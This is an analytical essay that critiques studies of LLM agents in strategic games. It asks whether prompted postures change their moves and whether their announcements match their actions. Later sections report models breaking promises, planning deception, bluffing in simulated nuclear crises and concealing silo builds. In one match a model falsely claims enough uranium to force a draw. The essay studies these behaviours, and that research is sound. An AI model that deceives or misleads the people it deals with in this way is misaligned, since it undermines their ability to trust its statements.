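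Even a neutral line can carry meaning. The model might read "none this turn" as a sign that nothing urgent is happening, so the design includes opposite postures. The "advance" and "hold" prompts differ by one word, so comparing them should largely cancel out any effect of receiving advice at all.

The researcher should also write each posture in several ways. In *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) gave two copies of GPT-5.2 the same strategic persona in different formats and had them play ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma. The copies cooperated 98.2 percent of the time with the "plain" version and 23.0 percent with the "descriptive" one. A researcher who tested only one version could have drawn the wrong conclusion about the persona.

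The second neutral run measures the noise floor. It is needed even at a temperature of zero, because models can still give different answers to identical requests, according to research that *Same Feedback, Different Answer* (2026) reviews. *MARO* (2026), a comparison of question-answering systems, ran every configuration three times to check that the differences between them were stable. *Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions* (2026) argues that about five repeats are often enough for question answering but that games need more, because each player's choices depend on an opponent's. Fixed positions avoid that extra noise because no opponent responds.

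For the same reason, fixed positions can't show effects that build up over a game. The change of format that Ye and colleagues tested shifted GPT-5.2's cooperation by 75 percentage points when it played a copy of itself, and by 27 on average when it played simple programs. DeepSeek-V3.2's cooperation shifted less against a copy than against the programs. In Chan's memory-free probe, holding was no more common under the Tarot prompt, although it was much more common under that prompt in the full games.

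### An example with 100 positions

Suppose a model with one army plays 100 fixed positions under this design, and we count how often its order differs from the one it gave in the first neutral run:

| Run compared with the first neutral run | Orders that differ | Excess over the noise floor |
|---|---|---|
| Second neutral run | 20 of 100 | None (this is the floor) |
| "Advance" | 38 of 100 | 18 points |
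| "Hold" | 26 of 100 | 6 points |

With "advance", 38 percent of orders changed. We would expect about 20 percent to change from running the same prompt again, so the effect of the posture is the remaining 18 points. Without the second neutral run, a researcher might attribute all 38 points to the posture.

Comparing the orders position by position shows whether chance could explain the excess. Only the "advance" order differed from the first neutral order in 30 positions, only the second neutral order did in 12, and both did in 8. If the posture had no effect, the "advance" run would amount to a third neutral run, and the 42 positions where only one order differed would split about evenly. A split of 30 to 12 or wider would then occur less than 1 percent of the time (p = 0.008). For "hold", the split is 17 to 11, which chance could easily produce (p = 0.34).

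To test whether the army did what the posture called for, which the excess doesn't show, we compare the opposite postures. Suppose the army advanced in 55 of 100 positions under "advance" and 34 under "hold". In 29 positions it advanced only under "advance", and in 8 only under "hold" (p = 0.0008). Changing the word from "hold" to "advance" therefore raised the rate of advances by 21 points. Ordinary variation between runs would produce some contrary positions anyway, so these 8 don't mean that the model sometimes acts against its posture.

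The excess can also be misleading if the posture recommends what the model usually does. Suppose that in one position, the model holds 70 percent of the time under the neutral prompt and makes one particular other move the remaining 30 percent. When given the posture "hold", it always holds. Two neutral runs will differ 42 percent of the time, but a neutral run and a "hold" run will differ only 30 percent of the time. The excess is therefore minus 12 points, even though the posture changed how the model plays.

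The solution is to repeat the posture runs as well and subtract the average of the two noise floors. Here the floor under "hold" is zero, so the average is 21 points and the corrected excess is 9. The corrected figure can be negative only through chance errors.

### Chess: different moves, but no noise floor

*Do Prompted Strategic Personas Influence Decision Making in Large Language Models?*, a chess study presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, comes close to this design. It reports 800 calls to a model on 199 different positions. The study gave the model each position under four prompts: neutral, aggressive, defensive, and one for a beginner who cares mainly about winning pieces. The prompt also listed the legal moves.

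The model chose the same move as under the neutral prompt in 26.0 percent of cases with the aggressive prompt, 17.0 percent with the defensive prompt and 29.5 percent with the beginner prompt. The study concludes that the personas alter decisions, but it doesn't report how often two runs with the neutral prompt produced the same move. Chess positions often offer around 30 legal moves, several of them about equally good, so a model could easily choose different moves when given the same prompt twice. If two neutral runs matched only 30 percent of the time, the beginner prompt would have had almost no effect.

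If none of the prompts had any effect, the three rates would be about the same. With 200 cases per prompt, chance would produce a gap as wide as the one between 17.0 and 29.5 percent only about one time in 100, even after allowing for the three possible comparisons. So at least one of the prompts probably changed the model's moves, although we can't tell by how much.

The changes only partly matched the prompts' names. As expected, the aggressive prompt scored highest on a measure of attacking play. But the defensive prompt produced the best chess overall, with 70.5 percent of its moves rated "best" or "good", so some of its departures from the neutral move may have been improvements that had little to do with defense.

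### Ludo: the effect of having any posture

In *LUDOBENCH*, Jain and Kumar (2026) tested six models on Ludo, in which players race four pieces around a board by rolling a die. Landing on an opponent's piece captures it and sends it back to the start, unless it is on a safe square. The models saw the same boards with no posture and with each of four postures. The "aggressive" prompt told the model to capture whenever possible, the "safe" prompt to prefer safe squares, the "greedy" prompt to bring pieces home, and the "unforgiving" prompt to retaliate for captures.

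Jain and Kumar scored how well each model's behavior shifted to match its posture, from 0 to 1. Most scores were between 0.3 and 0.5. The rates behind the scores are more revealing. On 40 boards, the model could either capture a piece or move to a safe square, and it captured this often:

| Model | No posture | Aggressive | Safe | Greedy | Unforgiving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Plus | 42% | 15% | 40% | 53% | 15% |
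| Qwen-2.5-7B | 61% | 71% | 63% | 80% | 39% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 10% | 20% | 15% | 23% | 25% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 66% | 84% | 88% | 75% | 72% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 29% | 19% | 9% | 21% | 19% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 34% | 14% | 11% | 17% | 17% |

Haiku captured more under all four postures, including the one that told it to play safely, and Scout and Gemma captured less under all four. Jain and Kumar call Haiku's result under the safe posture a "paradoxical inversion", but these models may have been reacting largely to being given a posture, whichever one it was. A neutral sentence of similar length would have tested this, but the baseline prompt had no persona text.

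Four models captured slightly more often under "aggressive" than under "safe", by 3 to 10 points. Haiku captured slightly less often, and Qwen-Plus much less. With 40 boards, a difference of 5 points is only two boards. Qwen-2.5-7B's row is especially unreliable because the rates leave out illegal answers, which it gave on 55 percent of these boards even without a posture.

The models ran at temperature zero, and the study reports no repeated runs, but another of its tests gives a rough idea of the noise. When the prompt mentioned that an opponent had earlier captured one of the model's pieces, Haiku, Scout, Gemma and Qwen-2.5-7B changed their choice on at most 6 percent of boards. Repeating the identical prompt would probably have changed fewer choices, so noise is unlikely to explain Haiku's jump from 66 to 88 percent.

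Some models may have failed to see which moves were captures. The prompt gave the positions of the pieces as numbers and did not list the legal moves, and the model had to name a piece before giving its reason. On boards where a capture had no strong alternative, DeepSeek-Chat captured 17 percent of the time when given the posture "aggressive", while a program that picked legal moves at random did so 45 percent of the time. Pham and colleagues also found that models could recall the rules of their game well and still lose track of its state. A researcher can check for this by asking the model, in a separate call, which moves fit the posture.

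### Splitting money: the label follows more closely than the offer

In *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors*, Yadav, Lan and colleagues (2025) told language models to be greedy, fair or selfless in an ultimatum game. One player proposed how to split $10, and the other accepted or rejected the proposal. After a rejection, the players tried again, for up to five rounds. The proposer also chose a strategy from a list ranging from "very greedily" to "very generously".

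The first strategy matched the instruction in 848 of 900 games for fair agents (94 percent), 896 of 899 for greedy ones (over 99 percent) and 740 of 899 for selfless ones (82 percent). The researchers assigned the instructions, so the instructions almost certainly changed the choice of strategy.

But an agent that is told to be greedy and picks the strategy "greedily" from a list has done little more than repeat its instruction. That choice is a stated posture, and the move is the amount the agent proposes. Greedy proposers ended up with 60 to 64 percent of the money on average, more than an even split but less than the 70 percent or more that the researchers expected. The comparison is slightly unfair, because the 70 percent applies to opening proposals and some proposers had to come down after a rejection. But even in their opening proposals, greedy agents missed their expected range by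 more than fair agents did.

Yadav and colleagues suggest that training models to be cooperative weakens the effect of instructions to be greedy or selfless. They did not compare models with and without this training, so this remains a guess.

Words and amounts can also diverge when no instruction is involved. In *Persona Vectors in Games*, Sun and Zhang (2026) changed a model's disposition by altering its activations, the numbers a neural network computes as it processes text. They had Qwen 2.5-7B respond to 50 moral dilemmas with prompts that either encouraged or discouraged altruism. They then took the average difference in activations between the two kinds of response and added a multiple of it to the model's activations while it played.

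When the model had $100 and could give any amount away, this steering raised its average gift from $15 to as much as $55. In a different game, the model had caused another player to lose $100 and decided how much to repay. Strong steering tripled another language model's rating of how altruistic the response sounded, but raised the repayment by only 50 percent.

Steering the model toward forgiveness sometimes made its words more forgiving but its choices less so. In games where the other player had betrayed its trust, the steered model wrote warmly about rebuilding confidence, then sent a cautious sum of around $30. Someone who read only its justifications would have concluded that the steering worked. The study covers only one small model, and the same rater judged the words and extracted the amounts from the replies, so the pattern needs to be checked in other studies.

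### A Risk-like game: personas that needed a questionnaire

Personas can also fail to affect how a model plays unless something translates them into a strategy. In *Do Persona-Infused LLMs Affect Performance in a Strategic Reasoning Game?*, Licato, Steinle and Hollis (2025) gave models 50 short character descriptions and had them play PERIL, a game of world conquest similar to Risk. Before each game, the model set weights for a list of rules of thumb, such as attacking when it has at least twice as many units as the defender. A program, rather than the model, then picked moves at random, favoring those with more weight.

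The researchers compared two ways of turning a character description into weights. In the direct method, the model read the description and the list of rules and wrote down the weights. In the other, the model answered a personality questionnaire in character, with items such as "I deserve special treatment." The researchers had decided in advance which rules each answer would strengthen or weaken.

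With the questionnaire, characters that another model had rated as strategic thinkers played better. The best player was a geopolitical strategist and the worst was a giggling child. For GPT-4o, the correlation between that rating and skill was 0.49 in one run and 0.40 in the other, compared with 0.08 and 0.05 with the direct method.

Licato and colleagues' data don't quite support their inference that persona prompting alone makes little difference to behavior. The players' rankings in two runs had a correlation of 0.52 for the direct method, against 0.28 for the questionnaire, so the direct weights must have differed enough to affect who won. We don't know whether the characters caused those differences, because the researchers generated GPT-4o's weights only once per method. If they had asked for each character's weights several times, they could have compared the variation between characters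 with the variation within each character.

The study also measures how well the characters played rather than whether they played in character. A character's apparent willingness to take risks didn't predict GPT-4o's skill under either method, but a reckless character might attack recklessly and still win about as often as a cautious one.

### Pacifists and sociopaths in a 2024 wargame

An earlier result suggested that models might ignore personas. In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o play American officials in a fictional crisis with China near Taiwan. A single model wrote a team of advisers' discussion and then chose the team's actions. The prompt described every adviser as a "strict pacifist" in one test and as an "aggressive sociopath" in another. The researchers found no statistically significant difference in the actions.

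With about 80 games per version, such a test would often miss a difference of less than 20 percentage points in any one action. But even 20 points would be surprisingly small for two such different teams.

The same models did react to instructions. Some prompts included the President's priorities, which were to protect American troops, limit damage to the fleet and avoid escalation. When these were included, GPT-3.5 fired on Chinese vessels more often, and GPT-4 and GPT-4o less often chose to hold fire unless fired upon. Both changes went against the priority of avoiding escalation.

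Later work shows that models don't generally ignore such descriptions. In *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write complete strategies for a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with an aggressive, cooperative or neutral attitude. GPT-4o's aggressive strategies cooperated in 26 percent of rounds against cooperative ones, while its cooperative and neutral strategies did so in 99 percent or more. GPT-4o also ignored the descriptions in the wargame, so that can't be a fixed trait of the model. The task may explain the difference, since the wargame asked the model to imagine how a group of people would behave instead of giving it an attitude of its own.

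Backstories still have mixed effects in newer models. In *How Personas Can Influence Agents to Play Split or Steal*, Leon, Rodrigues and colleagues (2026) gave four small models 20 backstories, including a profit-seeking charmer and a man who takes revenge when betrayed. In each round, both players chose whether to split or steal. Phi-4 and Ministral 3B split every time in most games, while two versions of Gemma varied much more.

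### Why models follow some postures and not others

| Study | What the prompt supplied | What the model chose | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Do Prompted Strategic Personas Influence Decision Making in Large Language Models?* | Style of play | A chess move | Moves probably changed, only partly in the style named |
| Jain and Kumar | Style and a priority | One of four pieces | Weak or inconsistent in most cases |
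| Yadav and colleagues | Greedy, fair or selfless belief | A label, then an offer | Label nearly always matched, offer less so |
| Licato and colleagues | Character description | Weights for rules of thumb | Character predicted skill mainly with a questionnaire |
| Lamparth and colleagues | Characters of a simulated team | Several of 21 actions | No difference detected |
| Willis and colleagues | Attitude | A strategy for a game with two actions | "Aggressive" stood out, "cooperative" resembled neutral |
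| Leon and colleagues | Backstory | One of two actions | Two of four models usually cooperated throughout |

These studies don't show whether a model is more likely to follow a posture when the wording is more direct, because none of them gave a model the same posture as advice and as an order on the same positions. In the wargame, models reacted to the President's priorities but not to the advisers' characters. The two differed in content as well as directness, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of directness. Direct wording is clearly not enough, because the Ludo prompts included the instruction "You must play with this persona style" and most models didn't follow it. Ye and colleagues varied the wording while keeping the persona the same, and this had a very large effect, but their versions differed in format and not in how forcefully they told the model what to do.

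There is better evidence that a concrete link from posture to action helps. The questionnaire in PERIL supplied one, because the researchers' scoring turned each answer into changes in the weights. That comparison is a partial test, since the questionnaire also spread the judgment over many small questions. Wang's results also support the idea, since an instruction to apply a poker rule mechanically roughly halved misapplications.

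Jain and Kumar suggest that "greedy" probably had the strongest effects in Ludo because it gave the model a specific goal, advancing toward home, while an instruction to be aggressive is vague. But the "aggressive" prompt was just as concrete, since it was an instruction to capture opponents' pieces whenever possible. On boards where the model could either capture a piece or bring one of its own home, the "greedy" prompt should have been decisive, but it had no effect on DeepSeek-Chat or Gemma. Both always captured when they had no posture, and they still always captured with the "greedy" prompt, which ranked finishing above capturing.

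The number of available actions explains less than one might expect. Split or Steal has only two, yet two of the models mostly ignored their backstories. A Ludo player chooses among at most four pieces, and most of the postures had weak effects there too. No study in the table varied the number of actions while keeping the game and the posture the same, so this explanation is also untested. Comparing studies can't replace such a test, because a model with more actions to choose from also tends to vary more between identical runs, which raises the noise floor.

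A posture may also have little effect when the model would have acted that way anyway. GPT-4o's neutral strategies already cooperated almost all the time, so a "cooperative" posture could change almost nothing. Sun and Zhang likewise found that prompts encouraging selfishness produced responses much like those produced without them. A researcher could test this explanation by using the repeated neutral runs to find positions where the model rarely chooses the order that matches a posture, then checking whether the posture has more effect there. This can't be the whole explanation, because DeepSeek-Chat and Gemma could have changed their moves in Ludo and didn't.

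The answer may also differ between models. *When Identity Overrides Incentives* (2026) varied both whether agents in four-player games had role personas and whether they could see the payoffs. The effect of seeing the payoffs depended on the persona and the model. An experiment on postures could vary how direct the wording is, how concrete the link is and how many orders are legal, using the same positions throughout, and then be repeated with several models.

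## Announcements made to other players

The model playing France had a reason to tell Germany that its army in Paris would stay where it was. If Germany believed this, it might not support its own army in Burgundy, and without that support the French attack succeeds. So a mismatch with France's orders, which looked odd in its private note, makes sense in its message to Germany.

A model chooses an announcement partly to influence the players who read it. How often its moves match its announcements therefore depends on whether it is honest, whether honesty benefits it, and whether it carries out what it has decided. A high match rate is also hard to interpret. A player may keep small promises for ten turns so that a rival believes a false one on the eleventh, or it may promise only what it would have done anyway, as Han did with its promises of peace.

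Game theorists call a statement cheap talk if it doesn't directly affect anyone's payoff and binds nobody. Between players who want opposite things, cheap talk shouldn't reveal much, because a rival could exploit any message that reliably gave the move away. But two allies in Diplomacy who want to avoid blocking each other by moving to the same province both gain from telling the truth. A model's announcements may therefore predict its moves in one game but not in another.

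To isolate the effect of an audience, researchers can ask a model for the same statement on the same positions, but tell it only half the time that rivals will read it. If its statements and moves mismatch more often with an audience, the extra mismatches are probably strategic. The main studies have instead used the models' private plans and written reasoning to interpret mismatches.

### Signals in simulated nuclear crises

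In Payne's simulation, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games and each model played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. Each turn, a model assessed the situation and forecast its rival's next action before choosing its own signal and action. The ladder of 30 options ranged from complete surrender, scored −95, to all-out nuclear war, scored 1000. The models saw verbal descriptions of the options but not their scores.

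Claude and GPT-5.2 took the action they had signaled on 72 to 75 percent of turns, and Gemini did so on 50 percent. Even Gemini's signals were probably informative, since a player who chose among 30 options without regard to its signal would rarely match it. The rate of chance matches depends on how widely a player spreads its choices, so a kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, would be more useful than the raw rate. An ordinal measure would be better still, because the options are ranked on a ladder. Anyone could calculate both from the full results, which Payne has published.

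The models' ratings reflected the difference between their rivals. They rated Claude's and GPT-5.2's recent signals "highly credible" about half the time, but Gemini's only 21 percent of the time.

Claude's overall rate conceals a large difference between mild and violent actions:

| Score of Claude's action | Matched its signal | Fell short of its signal | Exceeded its signal |
|---|---|---|---|
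| Below 200 | 84% | 13% | 3% |
| 200 to 500 | 27% | 3% | 70% |
| Above 500 | 40% | 0% | 60% |

Payne concludes that Claude built up trust when the stakes were low and exploited it when they were high. But the rows group turns by the action Claude took, and someone trying to predict Claude would know only its signal. Grouping by action tends to produce this pattern by itself, because a turn on which Claude escalated far beyond its signal lands in one of the lower rows, and a turn on which it made a strong threat but did little lands in the top row.

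Suppose a player's 100 turns look like this:

| | Mild action | Violent action |
|---|---|---|
| Mild signal | 80 | 10 |
| Violent signal | 0 | 10 |

When we group the turns by action, the player seems honest at low stakes and deceptive at high ones, because all 80 mild actions match their signals while half of the 20 violent actions exceed theirs. Grouping the same turns by signal shows that every violent signal was true and one in nine mild signals preceded a violent action, so a rival should believe this player's threats and worry about its reassurances. Claude's results may contain a similar pattern. In one game it signaled 175 and then chose 850, a strategic nuclear threat. That turn counts against Claude's honesty at high stakes, although the misleading signal was one of its milder ones.

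### Whether the mismatches were bluffs

The rules make it hard to see these mismatches as bluffs. Payne describes signals as a way for players to communicate within a turn, but under the detailed procedure a rival saw each signal only on the next turn, together with the action. A false signal could therefore affect the model's reputation, but it couldn't mislead a rival about the action it accompanied. Claude's jump from 175 to 850 came on turn 40, the last turn the game allowed, so there were no later decisions for its reputation to affect. If that signal was a bluff, it was based on a mistake about when the rival would read it.

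Payne also writes that Claude explicitly acknowledged its strategy, and quotes it as escalating "significantly above my predicted opponent action". The prompt required every model to explain how its action compared with its forecast of the rival's action. The quote makes that comparison and isn't about Claude's own signal.

There is better evidence that the models thought about their reputations in general. Gemini wrote, "My reputation for unpredictability is a tool, not just a trait." It went further than it had signaled at every level of escalation, so rivals couldn't learn when to trust it. But a model can write that it values being unpredictable without having planned any particular mismatch between its signals and its actions.

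### An accident that looks like a choice

The game in which an accident turned GPT-5.2's nuclear campaign into all-out war is also Payne's most dramatic example of deception. GPT-5.2 faced defeat at a deadline, and these were its last three turns:

| Turn | Signal | Action GPT-5.2 chose | Action the game carried out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 175 | 175 | 175 |
| 18 | 350 | 80 | 80 |
| 19 | 725 | 725 | 1000 |

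Payne's text explains the accident, but two footnotes say that GPT-5.2 "chose" all-out nuclear war on turn 19. A third footnote contains the same error about another game, in which GPT-5.2 chose 950 and an accident again raised the action to 1000.

Payne presents turn 19 as the moment when GPT-5.2 exploited its reputation for saying one thing and doing another. GPT-5.2's final signal was accurate, but its reputation still mattered, because Gemini cited the gaps between GPT-5.2's words and actions when it wrongly forecast a conventional mobilization.

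Accidents happened on 5 to 15 percent of nuclear-level actions and could only make them more violent. A match rate based on the actions the game carried out would therefore make models seem to exceed their signals on nuclear turns, where Payne reports that Claude did so. Accidents are probably too rare to explain rates of 60 and 70 percent, but they could inflate those rates. This is another reason to log the chosen action separately from the one carried out.

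### How much the game itself encouraged escalation

Payne's rules reward escalation. The side that chooses the higher action gains territory in proportion to the gap, and a lead of five points wins the game. No model ever chose any of the eight concessions on the ladder, which Payne calls "remarkable, puzzling, and somewhat alarming". The rules make this less puzzling, because a player who concedes loses ground unless its rival concedes at least as much. The ladder also has more options for escalating than for conceding, with 21 of its 30 options above the starting line.

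The scenarios and character briefs also influenced what the models did and wrote. One scenario included a warning to the rising power that its opportunity might not come again, and Claude cited this line when it decided to threaten a strategic nuclear strike. The brief for one of the two leaders described him as unpredictable, and his rival received an intelligence report that described him the same way. Gemini was partly playing its assigned role when it wrote about its reputation for unpredictability.

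GPT-5.2 won none of its four open-ended games against other models but won six of its eight games with deadlines, where it also escalated much further. Payne attributes this to time pressure but acknowledges that the games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so the two effects can't be fully separated. Playing the same scenario with and without a deadline would separate them.

Payne considers it a legitimate criticism that Cold War framing may have primed the models, but replies that each model played both sides and that the three behaved very differently under the same framing. This is good evidence that the models differ, but it doesn't show how much the game influenced all of them, because an influence on every model could leave the differences between them intact. Payne also cautions that 21 games are too few for statistical confidence in every finding and that the scenarios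 are a small sample of possible crises.

The objection applies more to the amount of escalation than to the match rates, since a violent scenario can raise both signals and actions. But the rules may also have widened the gap between signals and actions. Territory depends only on actions, and a model that learns this has a more direct reason to escalate its actions than its signals.

### Promises that the researchers assigned

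When a model writes its own announcement, its interpretation of the game may determine both the announcement and the move. Shi, Zhang and colleagues avoided this by assigning the announcements in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026). The prompt told the model what it had "publicly announced" and what the other players had announced, then asked for its actual choice. Nine models from six companies played six one-round games in groups of three, four and five. The researchers covered every combination of announcements, asked for each choice five times and used the most common answer.

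Two of the games were the Volunteer's Dilemma and the bill-splitting game. In a third, El Farol Bar, players enjoy going out only if fewer than half of them go. In the other three, players chose a number from 0 to 5, which set how many fish to catch from a lake that collapses if they take too many, how many tokens to put into a shared pool, or how hard to work when everyone's reward depends on whoever works least.

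The models broke 56.6 percent of their announcements on average. That sounds like widespread dishonesty, but we need to know how often a model would break its announcement if it paid no attention to it. Each possible announcement appeared equally often alongside any given set of rivals' announcements. A model that ignored its own would therefore break it half the time in a game with two options and five times in six in a game with six options. These are the rates for groups of five:

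| Game | A model that ignores its announcement | Average of nine models | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5-mini | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteer's Dilemma | 50% | 41% | 60% | 50% | 10% |
| Bill-splitting | 50% | 52% | 40% | 50% | 20% |
| El Farol Bar | 50% | 67% | 90% | 50% | 80% |
| Fishing | 83% | 69% | 57% | 83% | 38% |
| Shared pool | 83% | 54% | 48% | 83% | 0% |
| Laziest player | 83% | 60% | 50% | 83% | 3% |

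Across the six games, the nine models kept 43.4 percent of their assigned announcements. A model that ignored its announcements would keep 33.3 percent by chance, which gives a kappa of about 0.15. On average, the announcements influenced the models only weakly.

The average combines three different patterns of play. GPT-5-mini's rates are exactly what we would see if its announcements had no effect on its moves. In two of the games, Qwen3-30B nearly always did what it had supposedly announced. In El Farol Bar, with groups of three and four, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did the opposite of its announcement every time, so reversing the announcement predicted its move perfectly. Half of those reversals would have lowered Claude's payoff if the other players had done what they announced, so it wasn't simply taking advantage of them.

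It is debatable whether any of this counts as breaking a promise. The prompt told the model to maximize its payoff, and in the bill-splitting and shared-pool games one choice gives the highest payoff whatever the others do. A model that followed the prompt had to break every announcement that named a different choice. The announcement was also assigned to the model, which makes it closer to a given posture worded as a promise than to something the model chose to tell its rivals.

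Shi and colleagues argue that models that break assigned commitments would probably also break commitments they wrote themselves. That doesn't follow, because a model that writes its own announcement can choose one it is willing to keep.

They also had GPT-5.1 rate the reasoning behind 20,428 broken announcements, and it judged that most of the reasoning showed little or no awareness of breaking a promise. They infer that the models were mostly pursuing payoffs without reflection rather than deliberately deceiving anyone. This is plausible, but the prompt asked for only brief reasoning, and a model has little reason to mention a promise it never made.

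### Planned deception and later changes of mind

In *When Agents Lie*, much the same team let the models write their own announcements. Five copies of one model (GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 or Llama-4-Maverick) played each of the same six games for ten rounds, and the researchers repeated this 20 times. Each model therefore made 1,000 announcements per game. In each round, the players made a private plan, announced one at a time, and then acted. When a player broke its announcement, the researchers counted this as planned if the announcement already differed from the private plan.

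The table gives the share of announcements each model broke, followed in brackets by the share of those breaks that it had planned:

| Game | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Llama-4-Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bill-splitting | 97% (100%) | 27% (98%) | 98% (100%) |
| El Farol Bar | 49% (32%) | 37% (74%) | 99% (100%) |
| Fishing | 74% (54%) | 54% (89%) | 10% (28%) |
| Volunteer's Dilemma | 29% (4.5%) | 62% (44%) | 66% (87%) |
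| Shared pool | 26% (92%) | 20% (92%) | 88% (95%) |
| Laziest player | 15% (76%) | 0% | 25% (75%) |

No model was consistently honest or deceptive. Claude kept to all 1,000 of its announcements in the game that rewards players for matching one another's effort, where a false announcement would have gained it nothing. Shi and colleagues conclude that most broken announcements were premeditated. That is true of most cells in the table, but in the cells where a model did not break its word almost every time, the share of broken announcements that were planned ranged from 4.5 to 98 percent.

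The Volunteer's Dilemma shows why it helps to record all three steps. GPT-5.2's final action matched its public announcement 71 percent of the time but its private plan only 54 percent of the time. When it planned to say one thing and do another, it nearly always did what it had said. The private plan was likely a worse predictor because GPT-5.2 wrote it before hearing from the other players.

The planned shares may also overstate how often the models planned their breaks in advance. The planning prompt had separate questions for what the model would do and what it would say, which could suggest to the model that the two might differ. The final prompt then showed the model its plan. Kumaran and colleagues found that models tend to stick to earlier answers they can see, so this reminder may explain some of the agreement between plan and action. In the games with six options, the formula also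 counts a break as planned when the final action matches neither the plan nor the announcement, although the researchers write that such breaks don't count.

A model can also become more honest without changing its moves. In the bill-splitting game, Claude broke all of its announcements in the first round and only 6 percent in the second. Its average payoff stayed at 2.00, which is what each player earns when everyone orders the expensive dish, so Claude almost certainly kept ordering that dish and started announcing it. Its second-round announcements were more accurate, but they predicted its orders no better than assuming it would always order the expensive dish.

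In the Volunteer's Dilemma, GPT-5.2 broke 10 percent of its announcements in the first round and about a third from the fourth round on. An average over ten rounds can therefore differ from the rate at both the beginning and the end of a game. Researchers who test announcements should report the rate by round, particularly if players can see who has kept their word.

### When different models read each other's announcements

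Shi and colleagues also tested groups that mixed models. A single Llama among four copies of GPT-5.2 earned an average of 0.82 per round in the bill-splitting game, while the GPT-5.2 players earned 2.37. Among four copies of Claude, Llama earned 0.02 and the Claude players earned 2.62. The researchers suggest that Llama treated announcements as commitments and adjusted to them, whereas GPT-5.2 and Claude treated them as non-binding.

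We can check part of this account against the payoffs. All five players pay the same share of the bill, so any difference in their payoffs comes from what they ordered. The figures imply that GPT-5.2 and Claude almost always ordered the expensive dish in these groups. Llama ordered it about 70 percent of the time with GPT-5.2 and about half the time with Claude. So Llama did play differently from the others, although the payoffs don't show that it was reacting to what they had announced.

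Another result is harder to reconcile with the explanation. When two Llamas joined three copies of GPT-5.2, the Llamas earned 4.38 and the GPT-5.2 players 1.53. Those payoffs imply that GPT-5.2 ordered the expensive dish only about one time in ten, although it almost always ordered it with one Llama in the group. Someone should check this before relying on the idea that Llama is too trusting. A direct test would be to assign the other players' announcements at random and see whether Llama's order changed.

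### Which actions models mention

A model can also mislead a rival by leaving something out. In *Age of LLM* (Ricci, 2026), 15 models played 54 two-player war games on a small map, and each side could see only part of it. Each turn, a model could take up to three actions and send its rival one message. The usual way to win was to collect uranium, build a missile silo and launch a nuclear bomb before the rival did.

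Ricci compared each message with what its sender did that turn:

| Action | Turns on which the message mentioned it |
|---|---|
| Build a silo | 14% |
| Attack | 22% |
| Build a tank | 41% |
| Launch a bomb | 48% |

A chi-squared test gave p = 0.00002, but it compared silos with launches rather than with tanks. A second test, which compared rates match by match to allow for links between turns, gave p = 0.001. Models almost certainly mention launches more often than silos.

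That comparison is a poor test of concealment, as Ricci acknowledges, because a launch is the climax of the game and the obvious thing to write about, whereas a silo is one building among several. Tanks are a fairer comparison because building one is also routine. Ricci compares silos with tanks only descriptively, but the models built 112 silos and 576 tanks, so a gap of 27 points is unlikely to be due to chance.

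Even so, the gap doesn't show that the models were hiding their silos. The message was optional, and a model taking three actions may have left the silo out. In 36 percent of cases, the message sent with a silo was about peaceful or economic matters, which may have accurately described the other actions that turn. Ricci also identified mentions with lists of keywords, which can't easily separate announcements of a new tank from boasts about tanks already on the board, so the figure for tanks may be too high.

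Hiding a silo would still make sense, because enemy tanks can destroy it. To test whether models hide silos for this reason, one could make silos indestructible in half of the games. If models mention silos more often in those games, they are probably hiding them in the others to avoid attack.

The table also starts with the action and shows whether the message mentioned it. A rival needs the reverse, to predict the action after reading a threat. On that question, Ricci found that late in the game 28 percent of losers' messages and 27 percent of winners' contained a threat or a boast, so a rival could learn almost nothing from a message's tone about who was ahead. Ricci calls the losers' threats bluffs, but many of the losers couldn't have known they were losing, because a launch stayed secret until the bomb went off.

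In one match, a threat clearly worked. DeepSeek V4 Pro had 24 units of uranium but told GLM 5.2 that it had 25, the number needed for a bomb, and demanded peace. GLM 5.2 found the claim credible and accepted a draw. This was the only one of 14 peace proposals that any model accepted. A coder who marked the whole message as true or false would miss that the uranium count was false but the warning was fairly accurate, since DeepSeek needed only one more unit to launch.

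### Apologies, and mistakes about what counts as cooperation

Another player may reasonably take an apology as a sign that the sender will cooperate, even though it doesn't announce a move. *From Apology to Action* tested this in the Prisoner's Dilemma with GPT-5.5, Mistral Large 3, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The researchers told two copies of a model how the previous round had gone. Each copy decided whether to apologize, saw the other's decision and message, and then chose its next action.

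After betraying a cooperative partner, GPT-5.5 and Gemini nearly always apologized, and they then cooperated 96 and 99 percent of the time, respectively. Claude cooperated 73 percent of the time if it had apologized and 41 percent if it hadn't. After both players had defected, Mistral was less likely to cooperate if it apologized (49 percent of the time) than if it didn't (94 percent). In all 30 games where one Mistral player had just betrayed the other and neither knew of any earlier rounds, both players apologized and then both defected.

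These are associations, because the models chose when to apologize. Mistral may have apologized when it was already likely to defect. Testing whether the apology itself affected the next action would require assigning apologies at random, as in the experiment with assigned promises.

A model may also send a conciliatory message and then defect without meaning to deceive, because it has mistaken defection for cooperation. The prompts called the actions Option A and Option B and listed the penalties for each outcome, so a model had to work out from the penalties that B was cooperation. In the exchange where Claude described both players choosing Option A as cooperation, this mistake could explain both its message and its action.

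One exchange doesn't show how common such mistakes are. Claude's apologies after mutual cooperation may be related, but they appeared only in the version of the game where each player lost 5 points for mutual cooperation instead of 2. Claude may just have been apologizing for the penalty.

Researchers can guard against this confusion by having the model announce "Option B" instead of "I will cooperate", and by asking it in a separate call which option is the cooperative one. Similarly, in Diplomacy, the model can announce a specific order, such as "the army in Marseilles will hold". If it promises only to be friendly, the person coding the data has to guess which orders would break the promise, and the model may have classified those orders differently.

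## Plans and beliefs the model states for itself

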